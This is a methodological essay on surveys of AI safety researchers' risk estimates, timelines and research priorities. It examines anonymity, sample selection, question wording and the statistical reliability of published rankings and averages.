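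Giving a high estimate publicly can still cause problems. The reader who questioned Shlegeris went on to ask about his timelines, his estimate of extinction and whether he would accept a bet, and Shlegeris declined to work through the definitions in one of the questions. This is the burden of explanation Bensinger described, though it seems bearable. The social consequences are harder to judge from people who have already given public estimates. Soares and Yudkowsky belong to an institute whose respondents averaged 80% on Bensinger's second question, so their colleagues are unlikely to think them eccentric. A junior researcher whose employer sells the technology has more to lose, and such researchers are the least likely to appear on a list of public estimates.

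Some experts still avoid attaching their names to their views. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of Carlsmith's report, and *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* lists two anonymous reviewers, a software engineer and an academic computer scientist, as well as an economist who refused to let the funder publish their review. These three may have feared looking too worried or not worried enough, or just wanted to avoid an argument.

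Specialists could instead feel pressure to give higher estimates in public than they would anonymously. Nobody in the Summit's published sample gave less than 5%, and nine of the 59 gave 70% or more, so a very low estimate would stand out at a meeting like that.

### Reporting, selection and wording

One commenter on Carlsmith's report noticed that several public estimates were around 3%, while safety researchers were nearer 30%, and offered three explanations. Low numbers protect the credibility of a person or organisation, people who are very worried are more likely to go into safety work, and concern had grown in the meantime. Each could produce the whole gap. Leaving changes over time aside, the difference between an anonymous average and a public one has three parts:

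observed gap = reporting effect + selection effect + wording effect.

The reporting effect is how much the same people would change their answers to the same question if their names were attached. Anonymous and public estimates can also differ because different people answered (the selection effect) or because they were asked different questions (the wording effect). Only the reporting effect shows whether people understate their own risk estimates in public.

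The largest gap in the table is 23 points, between the mean of 40% on Bensinger's question 2 and the 17% average of the earlier named estimates. Excluding respondents who worked at MIRI or named no employer lowers the survey's mean to 28%, which removes 12 points. The three shifts that respondents reported when they read question 2 more narrowly were each at least as large as the remaining 11 points, so selection and wording could account for the entire gap. The reporting effect could still be ten points or more if the effects of selection and wording are smaller than they appear, but these data can't separate the three.

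Selection also affects how far the anonymous estimates can be trusted. Suppose everyone's estimate is an honest but noisy guess at the truth. People whose guesses are too high will be more likely to join the field, and its average will exaggerate the risk. But another commenter on Carlsmith's report pointed out that some people may be better at spotting danger early. If they join first, the field's high average will be more accurate than everyone else's. Either process could produce a large gap between specialists and the public, whether or not anyone is withholding their real estimate.

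An experiment could isolate the effect of anonymity on researchers' answers by asking them all the same question, telling a random half that their answers will appear next to their names, and promising the rest anonymity. A clear difference between the two halves would have to come from the difference in anonymity.

The organisers would also have to deal with refusals. Suppose that 30 of every 100 researchers put the risk at 60% and the other 70 put it at 10%, for an average of 25%. If half of the more worried group refuse to be named, and everyone else answers honestly, the named average falls to about 19%. The six-point gap would make it look as if researchers gave lower estimates when named, even though none had changed their answer. To avoid this, the organisers could first ask who would be willing to answer either anonymously or by name, and randomise only those people. Everyone else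 could answer anonymously, and if their estimates turned out higher than those of the willing group, that would be direct evidence that researchers who see more risk are less willing to give named estimates.

Sample size is the main obstacle to detecting a reporting effect by experiment. Answers at the Summit had a standard deviation of 24 points. With that much spread, an experiment would need about 93 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point effect, and about 370 to detect a five-point effect. Splitting the Summit's 59 respondents in half would reliably detect only effects of about 18 points or more.

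Asking the same people twice would require far fewer participants than surveying two separate groups, because each person serves as their own comparison. If a typical researcher's two answers differ by about ten points for random reasons, 34 people would be enough to detect a five-point effect. But people remember their first answer, which can influence their second. Someone who has already published an estimate of 10% may repeat it in an anonymous form to be consistent, and someone who has just given 40% in private may feel dishonest saying 15% in public an hour later. Waiting several months between the two surveys would help, as would randomly choosing half the researchers to answer under their names first.

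Neither design would detect people like the uneasy respondent of 2020 if they were less than candid even in the anonymous condition. The organisers could add a third group who answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the risk exceeds 25%, by randomised response, in which coin flips decide some of the answers. If the estimated share of people above 25% were higher in that group than in the ordinary anonymous group, the promise of anonymity alone would not have made everyone candid.

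## What alignment researchers believe and what they think their colleagues believe

Researchers can misjudge one another's views even when they are candid in public. The most direct test for this pluralistic ignorance in the field is AE Studio's survey, which asked alignment researchers for their own views and for what they thought the community believed. AE Studio announced the survey on 3 February 2024, and Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) published the results three months later in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*.

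Respondents rated most statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They first said how far they agreed with each claim, such as that AGI would arrive within five years, and later how far they agreed that the alignment community as a whole believed it. AE Studio then compared the spread of respondents' own answers with the spread of their predictions, and treated a clear difference as a mistake about what the community believed.

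### A ranking that everyone knew

Respondents also rated groups of research agendas from "very unpromising" to "very promising". They rated evaluations and interpretability highest, followed by practical work on current kinds of models, such as eliminating deception, editing a model's behaviour and making its goals robust. They gave lower ratings to getting AI systems to solve the alignment problem, and the lowest ratings to theory, which included provably safe designs and corrigibility (making AI systems accept correction).

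The researchers accurately predicted the community's ranking. A representative of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, said that its applicants and mentors for summer 2024 had similar priorities, so the ranking probably doesn't depend on who happened to answer the survey.

This result counts against the idea that researchers privately favour different agendas from the ones they think their colleagues favour. The doctoral graduate choosing an agenda could have learned the ranking by asking almost anyone in the field. But the result is little evidence of whether the ranking is right, because people in an information cascade can also see which agenda is popular and would predict its popularity correctly.

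AE Studio suspects that evaluations and interpretability are popular because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious progress, and that they are a local optimum (better than similar approaches, but not the best strategy overall). The survey had no question about why respondents liked an agenda. An evaluations researcher could reply that measurable progress is a good reason to prefer evaluations, because researchers who can't measure their progress may not notice when it has stopped.

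The low score for theory also covers a whole group of agendas, so a respondent who thought one theoretical approach was excellent and four were hopeless would presumably have rated the group as unpromising. AE Studio expects most of the approaches it is interested in to fall into this group, and warns against concluding that everyone should drop theory for interpretability.

### Doubts about the field's direction

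Respondents generally did not think current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. AE Studio listed this finding first among its results and took it as support for its own research strategy of pursuing neglected approaches.

The answers about coverage support that conclusion, but the answers about being on track are also compatible with several others. A researcher who expects the field to run out of time might want ten times as much interpretability research, or might want more time. Over 60% of respondents wanted more time, agreeing with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development."

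Only 34% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred a slower pace, but the two surveys asked different questions. AE Studio's statement also combines two policies, so a respondent who wanted development to continue at half speed might have given the same answer as one who wanted it to stop. When a reader objected to this, AE Studio replied that it had only wanted to know whether researchers found the current pace acceptable.

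Another reader filtered the public data and found that about 55% of respondents who had published a paper agreed with the statement, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. Any single figure for "alignment researchers" therefore depends on how many unpublished respondents it includes.

Respondents could also write about what the field was neglecting. Some called for more work with cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists, and some named research on AI that resembles the human brain. Others described the field as small, insular, poorly coordinated and too heavily influenced by a few leading figures. They worried that it had no objective way to measure whether research was helping, and suspected that it rewarded good communication more than good research.

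If a few people do have that much influence, the field resembles the version of the cascade example in which everyone defers to Ada because of her reputation. But the summary of the comments doesn't show how common this worry is. Because AE Studio had strong opinions on these questions, it had a language model summarise the answers. The summary describes the main themes without counts, so a complaint from three people could look much the same as one from thirty. AE Studio also published the anonymised answers, so a reader could count them.

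### Where the predictions missed

Respondents were less accurate about the community's views on other subjects. The table gives four of the mismatches that AE Studio reported.

| Claim | Respondents' own views | What they thought the community believed |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will arrive within five years | Most did not expect it | The community generally expects it |
| Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are incompatible | Leaned fairly strongly towards disagreement | Leaned towards agreement |
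| Researchers will have made significant progress on alignment before AGI | Hopeful, or at least not pessimistic | Less hopeful |
| Alignment should be more multidisciplinary | More than 55% agreed | Lukewarm |

Respondents also overestimated how much their community valued high intelligence, although effective altruists did so more dramatically in a parallel survey.

The second row is about whether safety research is compatible with making AI systems more powerful. Respondents also tended to reject the claim that nobody should do alignment research that might advance capabilities. AE Studio suggests they thought capabilities were advancing so fast that alignment research would hardly speed them up. They may also have thought that some safety research is worth a small acceleration in capabilities. Two respondents complained that these questions were unclear.

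The hope in the third row is compatible with the doubt about being on track, because a researcher can expect significant progress and still expect it to fall short of a solution.

### When the charts differ and nobody is mistaken

Each respondent predicted a single position for the community as a whole, and AE Studio compared these predictions with a spread of individual views. A difference between people's predictions and their own answers therefore doesn't always mean that somebody was wrong.

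Suppose 100 researchers rate a claim, and 15 strongly agree, 45 somewhat agree, 10 are neutral, 20 somewhat disagree and 10 strongly disagree. Everyone knows the exact figures. When asked what the community as a whole believes, all 100 reasonably choose "somewhat agree", because 60% agree and most of them agree only somewhat.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the researchers' own views average 3.35 and their predictions of their colleagues' views average 4. The charts show 60% agreement in their own views and 100% in their predictions. A standard significance test would put the probability of such a large difference arising by chance at about one in 10,000. The two sets of answers do differ, even though all 100 researchers know precisely what their colleagues think.

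Berg and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. They suggested that a better tool would let respondents predict the full distribution of answers, because people can interpret a question about the community "as a whole" in different ways. Some may give the average view, others the most common view, and others the view of whoever speaks for the field.

In the example, the question format exaggerated the direction in which opinion already leaned. It can't easily explain predictions on the opposite side of the scale from actual opinion, which AE Studio found for AGI within five years and for the conflict between capabilities and alignment. For AGI, "somewhat agree" could be a defensible summary even if most researchers didn't expect it within five years, for example if 40% agreed, 25% were neutral and 35% disagreed. But AE Studio reports that respondents got the skew of the distribution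 wrong, which suggests that their own answers leaned towards disagreement.

The result on multidisciplinary work is much weaker, because it could appear even if respondents knew their colleagues' views exactly. If 15% strongly agreed, 40% somewhat agreed, 25% were neutral, 15% somewhat disagreed and 5% strongly disagreed, the average would be 3.45 out of 5, which is closer to "neutral" than to "somewhat agree". Respondents who knew this and chose the nearest option would predict a neutral response from a community in which 55% agreed. The result on optimism could have the same explanation, since AE Studio describes the respondents' own views as hopeful or merely not pessimistic.

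### When the sample is wrong and the predictions are right

Predictions can also look wrong because the respondents don't resemble the community whose views they are predicting. Suppose that 55% of all alignment researchers expected AGI within five years, but only 40% of those who answered the open call did. Respondents who knew the field well would correctly predict that most researchers expected AGI within five years, but their prediction would not match the survey results.

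This possibility makes the objections to AE Studio's recruitment more serious. The reader who gave up partway through the form thought researchers might also have stayed away, or been less candid, because the organiser was a little-known, for-profit newcomer. AE Studio replied that a respondent's expectations about the sample were poor evidence of its actual makeup. It also reported that excluding various kinds of respondents made no statistical difference to its key results.

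That check is useful, but it compares only people who answered. If busy researchers at the leading AI companies mostly didn't respond and expected AGI sooner than others did, filtering the responses couldn't correct for their absence. They might equally have expected it later, so the direction of any error is unknown.

AE Studio's parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, shows that a community can misjudge its own views. The respondents worked on causes other than technical alignment. On average, they rated AI risk 3.84 out of 5 as a promising cause but predicted that their community would rate it 4.43.

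The format of the question could explain some of this gap. If everyone had known the true average and chosen the nearest option, the average prediction would have been 4. That would account for 0.16 of the 0.59-point difference, leaving 0.43. For the average to reach 4.43, at least 43% of respondents must have predicted "very promising". AE Studio noted that the best-funded causes matched the predictions more closely than they matched respondents' own views, and suggested that people had mistaken the main funders' priorities for the community's.

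A researcher who works on a larger survey of effective altruists disagreed. In that survey, people working for effective altruist organisations or directly on the movement's causes gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority. AE Studio replied that the two surveys had defined their samples differently, and that calling a cause promising is different from saying how many resources it should get. Both points are fair, but AE Studio also acknowledged that its respondents' predictions of the community's views were closer to the results of an earlier edition of the larger survey than their own views were. The respondents may therefore have known their community well but not been typical of it.

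No survey of comparable size can be used to check the alignment researchers' predictions in the same way. So the two strongest results, on AGI and on capabilities, could mean either that the researchers misjudge their community's views or that the sample was unusual.

### Asking for a percentage

Two years before AE Studio's survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) used a better format for asking researchers what their colleagues believe. It surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Respondents said whether they agreed with a statement and then predicted what percentage of the target population would agree, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. This made predicted agreement directly comparable with reported agreement.

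| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| NLP researchers should give higher priority to insights from other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on performance on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| Most recent research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |
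| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

The survey's largest gap between what respondents believed and what they predicted their colleagues believed was about scaling. Michael and colleagues concluded that popular discussion of large models might not reflect what the research community thought. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so many respondents may since have changed their minds about scaling. The survey is still a useful example of how to compare views with predictions.

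One weakness of this format is that people who don't know the answer pull the average prediction towards 50%. Suppose half of the respondents know the correct range and the other half choose one of the five at random. If each range is counted as its midpoint, as Michael and colleagues did, the average prediction would be 70% for a view held by 88% of the community and 30% for a view held by 17%. Guessing can also look like a shared mistake. When the true figure is 17%, four of the five ranges are too high, so most random guesses would be overestimates.

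Respondents predicted 47% on average for scaling, which is so close to 50% that they may mostly have been unsure, and Michael and colleagues note that these predictions varied a lot. The smaller gap on explainable models is better evidence of a shared misconception, because respondents predicted 36% when guessing would have averaged 50%, which was also the correct answer.

In the NLP survey, only 11% of respondents chose the correct range for their colleagues' support for drawing on other disciplines, compared with the 20% expected if they had chosen at random. AE Studio's respondents also seemed to underestimate their colleagues' support for multidisciplinary work, and the NLP result makes it more plausible that they did.

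Many NLP researchers wanted more interdisciplinary work than they were doing. Michael and colleagues suggested that this was because few people knew how to get useful results that way, so the support might be partly wishful thinking. AE Studio's respondents similarly named plenty of disciplines, including neuroscience, game theory and philosophy, but made few practical proposals for involving them.

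The NLP survey also had a clearly defined population, which lets readers see some of the bias in its sample. It covered researchers who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of these 6,323 people, 327 (about 5%) completed the survey. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the main professional association, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter.

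Academics made up 73% of the sample, and 85% of them wanted more attention to other disciplines, compared with 68% of respondents in industry. Even the industry figure was well above the average prediction of 53%, so having too many academics in the sample can't fully explain why the prediction was too low.

Respondents were poor judges of how well they predicted their colleagues' views. Those who were completely confident in their predictions missed by an average of 20.9 percentage points, while those who were slightly confident missed by 18.5.

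### A prediction about colleagues reported as a forecast

Readers can also mistake a prediction of other people's answers for a belief about the world. This happened in November 2025 with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP's first report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would be closest to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI could, for example, outperform any human software engineer. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes the survey question, in which respondents were asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each of three scenarios at the end of 2030.

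In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal, a pseudonymous writer, shows that the report had mixed up three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer?
- What percentage of the panel will answer "rapid"?

Respondents had received the third question, but a footnote described the second, and the main text presented the results as answers to the first.

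titotal gives the example of an expert who puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of recognising rapid progress if it happens, and a 20% chance of wrongly choosing "rapid" if it doesn't. Her answer to the second question should be

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36,

or 36%. The third question produces the same figure if she expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" in the first case and 20% in the second, and reports the average. But she thinks the 20% outcome is much more likely, so she could also sensibly answer 20%. The best answer depends on how the organisers score it. They penalised the square of the error, which favours the average.

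If all the experts had expected those same shares of the panel to choose "rapid", an average answer of 23% would imply that they put the chance of rapid progress at about 4%. If they had all misread the question and given their own probability, their average probability of rapid progress would be 23%. At least one respondent, an experienced forecaster, said he had misread it, and nobody knows how many others did.

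The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report but defended the question, arguing that panellists may never agree on whether progress was rapid, but in 2030 the organisers can count how many say it was and use that to measure who predicted well. The institute also said that none of the report's main findings depended on this result. titotal accepted much of this and noted that the problem affected one question out of 18, but considered that question one of the most important because few of the others were about AI progress in general. The proposed solution was to ask experts for their own probability and then add a question about the panel that the organisers could score.

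AE Studio avoided this mistake by asking both kinds of question and keeping the answers separate. But a commenter on titotal's post mentioned that researchers sometimes ask what other people think because respondents may reveal an embarrassing opinion more readily if they can attribute it to somebody else. An alignment researcher who privately expected AGI within five years, but was reluctant to say so, might have answered "disagree" for herself and "agree" for the community. Her prediction about the community would then be a better guide to her beliefs than her own answer. The survey was anonymous, so respondents had little reason to do this, but the data can't rule it out.

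### No repeat so far

No one appears to have repeated AE Studio's paired questions in 2025 or 2026. The closest successor is CaML's 2026 survey. Brazilek and colleagues introduced its second round by saying that people they had talked to had "very different intuitions" about where the alignment community stood. That would have been a good reason to have respondents predict their colleagues' views, but the survey covered only respondents' own views. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* calls for a more rigorous study of opinion in the field.

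The evidence on how well alignment researchers know one another's views dates mostly from February and early March 2024. AE Studio recommended checking this regularly, much as forecasters practice by comparing their predictions with what happened. The question about AGI is particularly out of date, since the five years respondents were considering will end in early 2029.

Repeating the survey could fix most of the original's problems with little extra effort. The organisers could ask respondents what exact percentage they predict will agree with each statement and how sure they are. They could also invite a defined group, such as everyone who had published an alignment paper in the previous three years, and ask for predictions about that group. If respondents then split 40 to 60 on AGI within five years and most of them had predicted at least 70% agreement, the question format could not explain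 the gap. A high response rate would remove most of the remaining doubt about the sample.

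## Which research areas respondents would give more resources

In 2024, alignment researchers rated evaluations and interpretability as the most promising agendas. These ratings don't show where another $10 million would add the most to existing work, because a promising agenda may already have most of the money and people it can use well.

### Promising areas and underfunded ones

People who compare charities or causes often estimate marginal value by multiplying three factors:

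harm avoided per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglect.

Importance is how much harm we would avoid by solving the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve. Neglect is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases the area's resources, so it is higher in areas with less money.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that solving interpretability would remove 20% of the risk from AI, and solving supply-chain security (keeping tampered hardware and software out of AI systems) would remove 5%. In both areas, each 1% increase in resources solves another 0.1% of the problem. Interpretability gets $100 million a year and supply-chain security gets $5 million. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase for interpretability, which removes 0.1% × 20% = 0.02% of the risk. For supply-chain security it is a 20% increase, which solves about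 2% of the problem and removes 2% × 5% = 0.1% of the risk. The extra money removes five times as much of the risk in supply-chain security, even though interpretability is four times as important.

A researcher who believed all these numbers could rate interpretability as the more promising area and still want the next million in funding to go to supply-chain security.

Whether respondents would give an area more resources also depends on how much they believe it gets now. Two researchers may both think an agenda should get 40% of the field's budget. If one believes it gets 20% now and the other believes it gets 60%, the first will call for more money and the second for less. Few researchers know how the field's money is divided, so some of the disagreement in these surveys may come from different beliefs about current spending rather than different views of the research.

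### A ranking of 76 technical areas

The IAPS survey comes closest to measuring the marginal value of individual research areas. O'Brien and colleagues divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas, and their 53 respondents rated an average of about ten each. They scored their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an additional $10 million or so over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then calculated

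promise = average importance × average tractability,

which can range from 1 to 25. They ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both questions. The table gives the top five and the bottom five, with the number of ratings in brackets.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
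| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether models deceive, scheme, persuade or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring and overseeing AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 72 | Control theory applied to AI safety | 3.09 (11) | 2.60 (10) | 8.04 |
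| 73 | Model robustness and oracle protection | 3.00 (4) | 2.67 (3) | 8.00 |
| 74 | Double descent and overparameterisation | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Implicit bias of optimisation algorithms | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscape analysis | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

The three lowest-ranked areas are all theoretical work on why deep learning works. Respondents favoured evaluations, as alignment researchers had in 2024. They favoured interpretability less. Validating and applying its methods came 13th, but analysing the features and circuits inside models came 60th.

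Respondents may have thought that interpretability already had plenty of money, or they may have had a lower opinion of it than the 2024 respondents did. The survey can't separate these explanations because it had no question about neglect. The word "additional" in the tractability statement does make neglect indirectly relevant, since another $10 million should achieve less in a crowded area. But a respondent could easily have overlooked this and considered only how hard the problem was.

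O'Brien and colleagues' main recommendation is that funders support several areas, including evaluations of dangerous capabilities. They describe these areas as undercapitalised relative to the risk, but the ratings alone can't establish that. The written comments offer some support, as five of the 31 respondents who prioritised this kind of work said the main bottleneck was a lack of funding for top talent.

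The promise score also doesn't measure how much good the money would do. Someone could strongly agree that an area would "significantly" reduce risk whether she expected it to remove a tenth of the risk or half of it, so an area with a score of 20 isn't necessarily twice as good as one with a score of 10. The threshold for severe harm is far below an existential catastrophe, so an area that might prevent human extinction could get the same importance rating as one that might prevent an expensive cyberattack. The score also leaves out harmful side effects. One respondent worried that forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, would help developers build more capable systems, offsetting its safety benefits.

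Asking about $10 million puts some areas at a disadvantage. Access control and interface hardening, which protects AI systems from unauthorised use, averaged 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability and ranked 44th. Supply-chain security and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) showed a similar pattern. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for such security work. That is plausible, but they did not ask respondents whether a larger sum would help. Respondents who doubted that $10 million would achieve much might have thought the work needed $100 million, or that money was not the main obstacle.

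### How precise the ranking is

Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it the highest score. At least one other person rated its tractability but left its importance blank. If a fourth person had rated its importance 3, the area would have dropped to joint fourth place, and a 1 would have put it joint fourteenth.

Averages of a few ratings vary more by chance than averages of many, so areas with few ratings tend to rank near the top or bottom. Six of the top ten areas and six of the bottom ten had at most four ratings on each question, compared with 16 of the 56 areas in between.

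The ranking is uncertain even for the area with the most ratings, the detection of hidden or previously unmeasured capabilities. Sixteen people rated it, and they agreed unusually closely. It came sixth with a score of 18.6. If its importance and tractability ratings were unrelated, the published variances imply a 95% interval of about 17.0 to 20.2, and scores in that range would place it anywhere from about third to about fifteenth.

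The interval is much wider for AI architectures designed to be provably safe, the area respondents disagreed about most. Its score of 13.1 put it 45th, but its interval of about 8 to 18 stretches from roughly tenth place to seventieth. Its average tractability was 3.33, close to neutral, but the variance is so high that some of the 12 people who rated it must have given it a 1, meaning they were sure $10 million wouldn't help, and others a 5, meaning they thought it clearly would.

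Comparisons between fields are also problematic because different people rated different areas. An area that averages 4 on both questions scores 16 and ranks 19th, while one that averages 3 on both scores 9 and ranks 67th. So if specialists in one field are one point more generous on each question than those in another, equally good areas can end up almost 50 places apart.

Every research area on interactions between multiple AI systems made the top 30, which O'Brien and colleagues take as a sign of growing concern about such systems. But none of these areas had more than seven ratings, all from people rating their own field. These people may know best how serious the risks are, or they may just think highly of their subject. O'Brien and colleagues could have tested this by asking everyone to rate the same five areas as well as their own, which would have shown whether some groups gave higher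 ratings in general.

O'Brien and colleagues also report that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or higher on both questions, which they interpret as broad optimism about the available opportunities. But if someone rates ten areas and has a 30% chance of rating each one highly on both questions, there is a 97% chance that at least one area will get two high ratings. The result is therefore compatible with respondents thinking that most areas were a poor use of money.

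The samples are too small for exact positions in the ranking to be reliable, but the ranking as a whole is still informative. Monitoring of AI agents scored 19.7, with nine ratings on each question, while control theory scored 8.0, with ten or eleven. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, though part of it could arise because some respondents rate more generously than others.

### Estimates from the 2026 Summit

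The IAPS survey covered only technical research, so a funder can't use it to decide whether technical research should get more money than policy work or advocacy. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees about all three, as well as their views on risk and timelines. The results cover the 59 people who agreed to publication.

| Estimate | Median | Mean | Middle half of answers | Range |
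|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing | 2033 | 2034 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Year by which AGI has a 25% chance of existing (48 answers) | 2030 | 2030 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |

The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers had adopted it. On this definition, 22% of respondents put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50% or more, and 73% gave at least that chance for 2035. Several said they gave later dates because the definition included manual jobs, and one of them said this added one to three years.

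Respondents understood disempowerment in different ways. One would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like today's existed. Another thought that most people already have little control over their lives, which made permanent disempowerment hard to define. The median of 25% therefore combines answers to somewhat different questions.

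People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Timelines account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates, so attendees who agreed about when AGI would arrive could still disagree widely about how dangerous it would be.

### What attendees wanted more of

The organisers asked whether, "on the current margin", the community working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various risks and fields. Respondents answered on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

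AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize lasting power, had the strongest support. It averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. "Better futures" work, which aims to make the long-term future go well rather than just prevent catastrophe, averaged +0.51.

Takeover by misaligned AI, which much of the field was founded to prevent, averaged −0.14, only slightly below zero. If individual answers had a standard deviation of about one point, the 95% interval would run from roughly −0.4 to +0.1, so chance alone could explain the negative average.

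Respondents who put the 50% date for AGI at 2032 or earlier leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards less. If 28 people with short timelines averaged +0.3, for example, the other 31 must have averaged about −0.5 to produce the overall average. The organisers attribute the negative average almost entirely to people with longer timelines. This makes some sense, since people who expect AGI within six years may want to put everything available into keeping it under control, while those who expect it later may think there is time to strengthen other areas first.

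In a separate question, 58 respondents were given 14 sub-fields and chose up to three that they thought most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15%, or about nine people, chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth.

The nine votes for technical research are close to what random choice would produce. If all 58 people had picked three sub-fields at random, about 12 would have chosen it, give or take three. Attendees could also have left it out because they considered it the fourth most urgent sub-field, or because they thought it the most important but already well funded. So although the result is decent evidence that attendees did not see technical research as the main gap, it is poor evidence that they thought little of it.

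Some respondents' comments show that they considered how neglected each area was. One thought all the listed issues were extremely important and focused on which seemed most neglected. Another wanted to give fewer resources to AI-enabled bioterrorism, because national security agencies were likely to deal with it, and more to preventing an authoritarian state, because those agencies might help create one.

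The IAPS survey can't be used to check support for work on human takeover. Its list included methods for limiting the concentration of power through AI, but this was one of the 29 areas with too few ratings to rank.

### The dispute over the guest list and the memos

One reader of the published results called the process an echo chamber. He said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by some of the most prominent people in that circle, then polled the attendees and presented the results as the views of "leaders and key thinkers". Several widely read memos had argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, which then came first in the survey. The reader guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

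The organiser who replied agreed that the guest list was selected for certain views, as one would expect at an event about existential risk. He also confirmed that some talks and some of the most popular memos had emphasised human takeover, and that some people had filled in the survey after reading those memos. But he thought the influence was smaller than the critic implied. The organisers had highlighted a few memos at first but soon switched to ranking them by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks from aligned AI did well in those votes, while some of the memos highlighted at first did less well. He had also heard disagreements about the field's priorities beforehand, which was part of the reason for the survey. He didn't have full data, but he thought many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos or saw the full agenda.

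The votes show that attendees liked the memos on human takeover. This is weak evidence against the criticism, because both sides would expect that result, whether the memos had persuaded attendees or only repeated what they already thought.

If the memos had raised the answers of 30 of the 59 people by one point each, the average without them would have been about +0.27 instead of +0.78. Human takeover would then have lost its clear lead, but the answers would still have leaned towards more work on it.

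If attendees changed their minds because the memos contained good arguments, their answers are still useful, but they are not 43 independent judgements. The organisers could check how much the memos influenced the answers by comparing early responses with late ones, if their survey software recorded when each was submitted. Next time, they could send out the survey before any reading material.

Comparing early and late answers would not address the complaint about the guest list. Another critic thought the organiser had misunderstood this complaint, because many people who care about existential risk belong to other intellectual circles. He named five, centred on MIRI, the campaign to pause AI, academic machine learning, Anthropic, and research on multi-agent and social risks. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five had been decently represented. The critic replied that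 a better test would be whether the organisers had invited each circle's sharpest opponents of the prevailing view, and guessed that the Summit would do moderately well on it. He also objected to calling everyone at such a large event a leader. On that view, even a perfectly balanced guest list would produce an average that gave a few original thinkers' answers the same weight as those of people who mostly followed them.

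### Two ways to read "more"

The critic of the memos also found the question about the margin confusing. He suspected that some attendees had answered as if the total budget could grow and had voted for more of nearly everything. Others might have assumed a fixed budget, where more money for one risk means less for another.

Suppose 60 people agree completely about priorities. They all think that every risk deserves more money than it gets, that human takeover is the most underfunded, and that misaligned AI already has the largest share. Half read the question as letting funding grow for every risk, and half read it as dividing a fixed budget. They might answer as follows.

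| Area | "Grow everything" | "Divide a fixed budget" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover | +2 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Better futures | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Misaligned AI takeover | +1 | −1 | 0 |

All 60 respondents would spend more on misaligned AI if the budget grew and would take money from it if the budget were fixed, so none of them are content with current spending, even though their average answer is zero. Answers of +1 and −1 can also produce the Summit's actual average of −0.14, if 43% of people answer +1 and 57% answer −1.

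The three areas rank in the same order under both readings, apart from a tie. Whether a respondent assumes a growing or a fixed budget mostly shifts all their answers together, so the 0.92-point gap between human takeover and misaligned AI at the Summit is more reliable than the sign of either number. The organisers could remove much of the ambiguity from their existing data by subtracting each respondent's average across all areas from each of that person's answers.

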